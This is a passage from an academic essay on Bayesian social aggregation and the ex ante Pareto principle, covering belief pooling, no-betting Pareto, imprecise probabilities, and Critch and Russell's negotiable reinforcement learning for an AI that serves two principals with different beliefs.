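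Geometric pooling gives the right answer for the urn if the states describe both balls. Each person has ruled out the states in which their own ball is black. Geometric pooling gives no probability to a state that anyone with positive weight has ruled out, so only "both white" is left. But if the only states are "even" and "odd", the two people have identical beliefs, and geometric pooling returns 0.1, just as linear pooling does. Even Dietrich's very weak Pareto condition then requires the wrong answer. The condition is safe from spurious unanimity, as he describes it, only if the states are detailed enough to record what each person has seen.

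Geometric pooling also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided, even when nobody has private information. Suppose we divide "no rain" into "sunny", to which Ann gives 0.04 and Bob 0.64, and "cloudy but dry", to which both give 0.16. Their probabilities for rain are still 0.8 and 0.2, but the pooled probability rises from 0.50 to 0.56. Linear pooling would leave it at 0.50. Dietrich replies that thinking about finer possibilities often changes people's own beliefs, so linear pooling isn't stable in practice either. This weakens the objection but doesn't explain why the planner's probability should change when Ann's and Bob's have not.

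If neither method is right in every case, perhaps the Pareto principle should not require either one. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Marcus Pivato and Élise Flore Tchouante argue that choosing the planner's utilities is an ethical problem, choosing its probabilities is an epistemic one, and one theorem need not solve both. For the ethical problem, they use events on which even people with very different beliefs nearly agree. People may disagree about how warm Saturday will be, but they will all assign a probability of about one half to the sixth decimal digit of the temperature being even. Under mild assumptions about their beliefs, they agree more closely as we move to later digits. Applying a Pareto condition only to preferences that persist along such a sequence is enough to make the planner's utilities a weighted sum of individual utilities, and it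 doesn't constrain the planner's probabilities. Private information hardly affects distant digits, so the problem with the urn doesn't arise.

For beliefs, Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate condition that requires the planner to follow unanimous preferences between acts with only two possible outcomes, provided everybody ranks those outcomes the same way. If the planner is Bayesian, this again produces linear pooling. The urn is a counterexample to this condition, because bets on "even" and "odd" for a shared prize are acts of this kind. The condition on utilities is therefore easier to defend. Much like the ex post principle, it leaves the verdict on Ann and Bob's bet to the planner's own weights and probabilities.

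### Agreement without betting

In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so both groups favor the bridge. Mongin concludes that even here their agreement does not bind a planner. If he is right, the ex post Pareto principle fails as well, which is further than most economists would like to go.

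In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) trace the problem more narrowly to trade based on incompatible beliefs, which may mean that somebody is mistaken. Trade based on different tastes is generally desirable, because tastes cannot be wrong. They therefore count a unanimous preference only if some single belief, not necessarily anybody's own, would lead everyone to prefer the same option.

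Ann and Bob's bet fails this test. It beats the fair lottery for Ann only if the probability of rain is above one half, and for Bob only if it is below. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives an example from politics. Supporters and opponents of an amendment may all welcome a two-thirds majority rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. No single belief about the voters could justify both sides' support for the rule.

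The test still respects some agreements between people whose beliefs differ. Suppose an act is worth 1 to both Ann and Bob if it rains and 0 otherwise, and both prefer it to a certain 0.1. Two people who both believed the probability of rain was 0.5 would also prefer it. The restricted principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler does not cover this case, because Ann and Bob disagree about the probability of rain. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, suggest that the test may be too narrow for people who are not Bayesian.

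The no-betting condition can serve as a standard for judging trades without ranking every pair of options, but imposing it on a Bayesian planner does not avoid the impossibility. The earlier planner, who gives Ann a weight of 0.7 and rain a probability of 0.7, violated the Pareto principle on a pair of options worth 0.785 and 0.76 to Ann, and 0.025 and 0 to Bob. A shared belief of 0.8 in rain supports both people's preference for the first option, since Ann already holds that belief and Bob's gain doesn't depend on the weather. The no-betting condition therefore applies, and the planner violates it. Every Bayesian planner who gives positive weight to both people violates the condition on some similar pair, because such a planner must disagree with at least one of them about rain.

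Mongin and Pivato write that every proof of the impossibility has to use a spurious unanimity. That is correct only if "spurious" covers all agreement for different reasons, because in this proof Ann's and Bob's reasons differ but do not conflict.

The impossibility disappears under a stricter test, which counts a unanimous preference only if everyone would keep it under Ann's belief, Bob's belief, and every belief in between. A planner whose probability for rain lies between 0.2 and 0.8 then satisfies the condition for any positive weights, because everyone would gain according to the planner's own probabilities. Nakada and colleagues describe a related standard for financial markets, belief-neutral efficiency, which requires an allocation to be efficient under every belief in such a range.

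A drawback of the restriction is that the planner may overrule people on matters that concern only them. Suppose the planner gives rain a probability of 0.5 and must choose between "A if it rains, otherwise N" and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.6 and otherwise N. Ann values these at 0.8 and 0.6, and neither option affects Bob. The planner values them at 0.5 and 0.6 on Ann's behalf, so it chooses the lottery. Nobody is betting against Ann, and the planner overrules her only because it disagrees with her about the weather. Every Bayesian planner who gives positive weight to both people will overrule Ann or Bob in this way in some choice that does not affect the other.

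## Keeping the Pareto principle: group choice without a single belief, and AI with several principals

A planner who wants to keep the full ex ante Pareto principle has to stop being Bayesian. The simplest way is to calculate each person's expected utility from an act using that person's own beliefs, multiply it by the person's weight, and add up the results. If every weight is positive, this additive rule satisfies strong Pareto, because anything that raises one person's expected utility and lowers nobody's also raises the sum.

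With weights of one half, the rule values Ann and Bob's bet on the weather, "A if it rains, B if not", at 0.8 and the fair lottery at 0.5, so it ranks the bet higher, as they both do. It also always ranks options that affect only Ann as she does. The rule uses Ann's probability of rain, 0.8, for a bet on rain that pays out in A, which Bob doesn't care about, and Bob's probability, 0.2, for one that pays out in B.

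### A planner without a definite belief

The table shows what A and B add to the planner's value for an act in each kind of weather. Each number is half the probability that the person who wants the outcome assigns to that weather.

| Outcome | If it rains | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For a Bayesian planner, each number would be a probability times a utility, and the utilities of A and B would each be the same in both columns. Dividing the first column by the second would then give the planner's odds on rain, and both rows would give the same odds. But the row for A gives 4:1 and the row for B gives 1:4, so the numbers can be probabilities times utilities only if the utilities vary with the weather.

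Once utilities may vary with the weather, we can no longer infer a probability from the planner's choices. The planner might think rain 50% likely and give A a utility of 0.8 on a wet day and 0.2 on a dry one. The same choices would fit if it thought rain 80% likely, valued A at 0.5 in any weather, and valued B at 0.125 on a wet day and 2 on a dry one. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits these choices, given suitable utilities.

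State-dependent utility can be rational. Mongin gives the standard example of a person whose utilities depend on whether they are alive or dead. But neither Ann nor Bob values anything differently in the rain. The planner's utilities depend on the weather only because Ann and Bob disagreed about it beforehand.

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that if a planner satisfies Pareto indifference and the axioms of expected utility, but its utilities may vary with the state, it must value acts by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant. He finds this solution unsatisfying because "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

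He then tries to give the planner a belief again, using a method Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed in 1983. We ask what people would prefer if they had to use given probabilities, infer their utilities in each state from the answers, and use those utilities to work out their actual probabilities. Suppose Ann, Bob and the planner all had to treat rain as 50% likely. They would then share a belief, so under Pareto indifference the planner's utilities would be Harsanyi's weighted sum, which doesn't vary with the weather. No probability of rain, combined with those utilities, gives the additive planner's actual preferences, so the impossibility returns.

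If people's own utilities vary with the state, the impossibility returns only in part. The planner must copy somebody's relative probabilities among the states in which people's utilities are affinely independent, but not necessarily elsewhere. Mongin thinks that assuming such independence in every state would be too strong. For example, an adventurous holidaymaker and a quiet one may prefer different activities in good weather, while in bad weather neither cares which they do. He also admits that people may find it meaningless to say what they would prefer under probabilities they don't believe. He concludes that state-dependent utility has not provided a way out, and states a "highly qualified" preference for giving up the ex ante Pareto principle instead.

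How much the missing belief matters depends on what the planner is for. An insurer can't use the additive rule to find out how likely a flood is. Someone who only has to choose between acts can use it, since it ranks all of them consistently, although the probabilities its choices seem to assign to the weather change with the prize.

### A planner with a range of probabilities

A less drastic idea is to let the planner hold several probabilities at once. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) study people who prefer one act to another only if it does at least as well under every probability they find plausible. If neither act does, they leave the two unranked. In one example, the French government puts the probability that warming will reach 4°C under a European climate policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. When the governments'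 utilities are independent, the European Commission can satisfy the Pareto principle and give weight to both governments only if its own range lies within their overlap, from 40% to 50%.

To see why, suppose the Commission also found 30% plausible. An act benefits Britain only if warming reaches 4°C, while a lottery gives Britain the same benefit with a known chance of 35%. Neither affects France, so France is indifferent. Britain prefers the act, since its lowest probability is 40%. The Commission doesn't share that preference, because at 30% the lottery is better.

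Allowing the planner a range of probabilities helps only people who are unsure enough for their own ranges to overlap. If a government has one exact probability, either the Commission adopts it or the government gets no weight. If everyone has an exact probability and no two are the same, as with Ann and Bob, the planner has to adopt one person's probability, so allowing it a range makes no difference.

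Nakamura shows that even an overlap may not be enough if plausibility comes in degrees. Each probability carries a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible ones and larger for less plausible ones. A person prefers one act to another if, under every probability, its expected utility plus the penalty is at least the other's expected utility. Less plausible probabilities can therefore block a preference only when a lot is at stake. When the stakes are small enough, the argument about Britain applies to the most plausible probabilities alone. So if France finds 45% most plausible and Britain 46%, the Commission must ignore one of them, even if both take the whole range from 10% to 60% somewhat seriously. These preferences need not be transitive, so the impossibility holds even when we require much less of a rational planner.

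A planner with a range of beliefs also has to choose between acts that it cannot rank. Danan and colleagues suggest valuing each act at a mixture of its lowest and highest expected utility, with a cautious planner putting more weight on the lowest. But they note that if the individuals have complete rankings that are sensitive to imprecision in this way, the Pareto principle is again impossible to satisfy, even when everyone has the same beliefs.

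The planner has more options if the Pareto principle applies to only some unanimous preferences. Danan and colleagues consider a "common-taste" condition, which applies only when everyone has the same utilities, up to scale, for all the outcomes that the two acts being compared might produce. Under this condition, the planner's probabilities must be weighted averages of probabilities that individuals find plausible. Mudekereza (2025) points out in *Robust Social Planning* that the belief-neutral criterion for judging financial markets is a special case, in which the planner keeps all such averages.

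Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, use a reversed form of the Pareto principle, under which the planner may not consider X at least as good as Y if no individual does. For people who can rank everything, this amounts to respecting unanimous strict preference. But someone with a range of probabilities may decline to call X at least as good as Y because they can't decide, and the condition treats this the same way as a strict preference for Y.

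This principle is even harder to satisfy than the usual one. Suppose two politicians both put the probability of some event between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform is worth 30 to the first if the event occurs and −70 if it doesn't, and the reverse to the second, while the status quo is worth 0 to both. The first expects to gain 10 from the reform at a probability of 0.8, and the second expects the same at 0.2, so neither will judge the status quo at least as good as the reform. Yet their combined loss from the reform is 40 whether or not the event occurs, so a planner who weights them equally prefers the status quo under every probability. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when utilities are independent, a planner can give weight to more than one person only if those people all share a single exact probability, not just a range.

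Their condition becomes harmless when they too restrict it to people with the same tastes. For any list of one plausible probability from each person, the planner's range must include some weighted average of the probabilities on the list. The table applies these conditions to the Commission, using both the original French range and a narrower one that doesn't overlap with Britain's.

| Condition on the Commission's range | France 10–50%, Britain 40–60% | France 10–30%, Britain 40–60% |
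| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto principle, with weight for both | Within 40–50% | Impossible |
| Common-taste condition of Danan and colleagues | Within 10–60% | Within 10–60% |
| Common-taste condition of Kurata and Nakamura | Includes all of 40–50% | Includes some value from 30% to 40% |

The common-taste conditions are reasonable guides to forming a group's beliefs, but they don't preserve the Pareto principle in cases like Ann and Bob's bet. Ann and Bob rank A and B in opposite ways, so neither condition applies to the bet, and a planner with equal weights remains indifferent between the bet and the lottery whatever range it adopts. To respect such agreements and still give both people weight, the planner has to return to the additive rule.

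### One machine for two owners

Research on AI systems with several principals, the people or bodies a system acts for, has used the additive rule. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two principals, perhaps a couple or two countries, who might build one machine together instead of one each. They must agree on a policy, which determines what the machine will do after any series of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for both, each judging by their own beliefs at the time of the agreement. Critch proves that the Pareto optimal policies are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities.

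In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between its two owners, here called Ann and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ann is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

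No robot with fixed weights can achieve 27 for both Ann and Bob. Let *r* be Ann's weight and 1 − *r* Bob's. Giving Ann everything scores 30*r*, an even split scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*). These scores don't depend on the colour, so the robot always gives Bob the whole cake if *r* is below 1/3, always splits it if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and always gives Ann the whole cake if *r* is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. The robot could break the tie by colour, but Ann would still never get more than half. The same is true for Bob at 2/3.

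Critch and Russell's theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal machine does instead. After making observations *o*, it chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁ *P*₁(*o*) *E*₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂ *P*₂(*o*) *E*₂[*U*₂ | *o*]

Here *w*₁ is the first principal's initial weight, and *P*₁(*o*) is the probability of the observations under that principal's original beliefs, given the machine's past actions. *E*₁[*U*₁ | *o*] is the principal's expected utility from the action under their beliefs after updating on the observations. The second half of the formula has the same terms for the second principal. So the machine calculates each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs, and multiplies each principal's initial weight by how well their original beliefs predicted the observations.

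This follows from the additive rule. Ann's expected utility from a policy is a sum over everything the machine might observe. Each term is the probability she gives to an observation times her expected utility given that observation. Bob's is a similar sum, so the machine can group the terms by observation and maximise each group separately. When it sees a red cake and the initial weights are equal, it multiplies Ann's utilities by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Ann the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If Ann and Bob had the same beliefs, the two factors would always be equal and the weights would not change, which is Harsanyi's result.

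The weights change just as probabilities do under Bayes's rule. The machine acts as if it were unsure whether the world works as Ann believes and her utilities are the right ones to pursue, or the world works as Bob believes and his are. Critch remarks that this conflates what is with what ought to be. He suggests that people who feel they can settle moral questions by observing the world may be doing something similar.

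The weights can change fast. Suppose the machine makes three observations, each of which Ann thought 90% likely and Bob 10% likely, and neither of them revises their predictions. The ratio of their weights shifts by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If they began with equal weights, Bob now has about 0.14% of the total. Milder disagreements have the same effect more slowly. If Ann gives each observation a 60% chance of going one way, Bob gives it 40%, and Ann is right, the same shift takes about 80 observations on average, which is not many for a machine that runs for years. The weights settle only if the two principals learn from what the machine sees and their predictions converge.

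Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, turn the theorem into a working program. They combine the two principals' views of the world into one planning problem that begins with a hidden coin toss, weighted by *w*₁ and *w*₂. The coin decides whose beliefs are true and whose utilities count, and the program never observes the result. A policy that is optimal for this single problem is Pareto optimal for the two principals. They ran a simple agent of this kind in a simple environment, and it settled bets between its principals as the theorem predicts. This shows that the design can be built, though it does not show that real principals would be content with it.

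### Should a shared system settle its owners' bets?

The alternative is a Bayesian system with its own probabilities and a fixed weight for each owner. If the weights are equal, it always splits the cake, and both owners would agree in advance to replace it with a robot that settles their bet. The impossibility theorem implies that, outside special cases, any Bayesian system that gives weight to two principals with different beliefs and values will reject an option they both prefer in some similar choice.

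That is an objection only if the agreement deserves respect, and the cake is a clear case of spurious unanimity. The bet gives Ann and Bob a total of 30 whatever the colour, while an even split gives them 40, so the bet fails the no-betting test.

Critch replies that the question of whose values a shared system should serve is moot if nobody builds one. Parties who find the terms unattractive will build separate systems. For countries, this could mean an arms race that leaves each less time to make its system safe.

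The reply is strongest when the parties are overconfident. Suppose Ann and Bob could instead race for the whole cake, and each is 80% sure of winning. Each expects 24 from racing, so both would turn down an even split worth 20 but accept a bet worth 27. If each expected only 10 from the race, the even split would be enough to keep them from racing. The danger of a race therefore justifies building in bets only when the parties would otherwise race, and it doesn't show that the bets are good for them.

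The owners must also stick to the agreement after one of them has lost. When the robot sees a red cake, Bob gets nothing and has good reason to switch it off. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after the machine has settled their bets, and that a realistic model would let them keep some control. Bob's position is worse after three bad predictions, when he has almost no weight in any later decision. He accepted that risk because he put its probability at one in a thousand. But he has lost his say over the machine's aims because he was wrong about facts that may have nothing to do with his own aims. Pareto optimality sets no lower limit on his weight. As Critch points out, even a machine that serves one principal and ignores the other from the start is Pareto optimal.

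Private information is another difficulty. The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Ann hasn't, his opinion is evidence for her, and Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. Without such an exchange, the additive rule can make a losing bet. In Mongin's urn example, it bets on "odd" when both people have drawn white, and loses, while a Bayesian system that learned of both draws would win.

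The principals may not report their beliefs honestly, either. Suppose Bob is still 90% sure the cake is green, but Ann is only 60% sure it is red. With equal initial weights and honest reports, the robot gives the whole cake to Ann if it is red and to Bob if it is green, so Ann expects 0.6 × 30 = 18. If she claims to be only 50% sure, the robot still gives her the whole cake if it is red. But if it is green, giving it all to Bob scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores (0.5 + 0.9) × 20 = 28, so the robot splits it. By her real beliefs, Ann now expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Critch lists this among the problems that a satisfactory scheme would have to solve.

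A Bayesian system avoids these problems if it can gather the facts for itself, but its owners have to accept its probabilities. They may be reluctant to do so, and may still disagree with each other, even if it forecasts much better than they do. In the cake example, Ann and Bob both trust the robot to see the colour correctly, and they will agree once it has looked. They want the bet because they disagree now about what it will see.

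Owners who can enforce contracts can instead keep the bet out of the machine. They could let the robot split every cake and promise each other that Bob will give Ann his half if the cake is red and Ann will give Bob hers if it is green. Each again expects 27, and they can limit their stakes or stop betting without changing what the robot does. Two countries with no court to enforce such a promise have more reason to build the bet into the machine.
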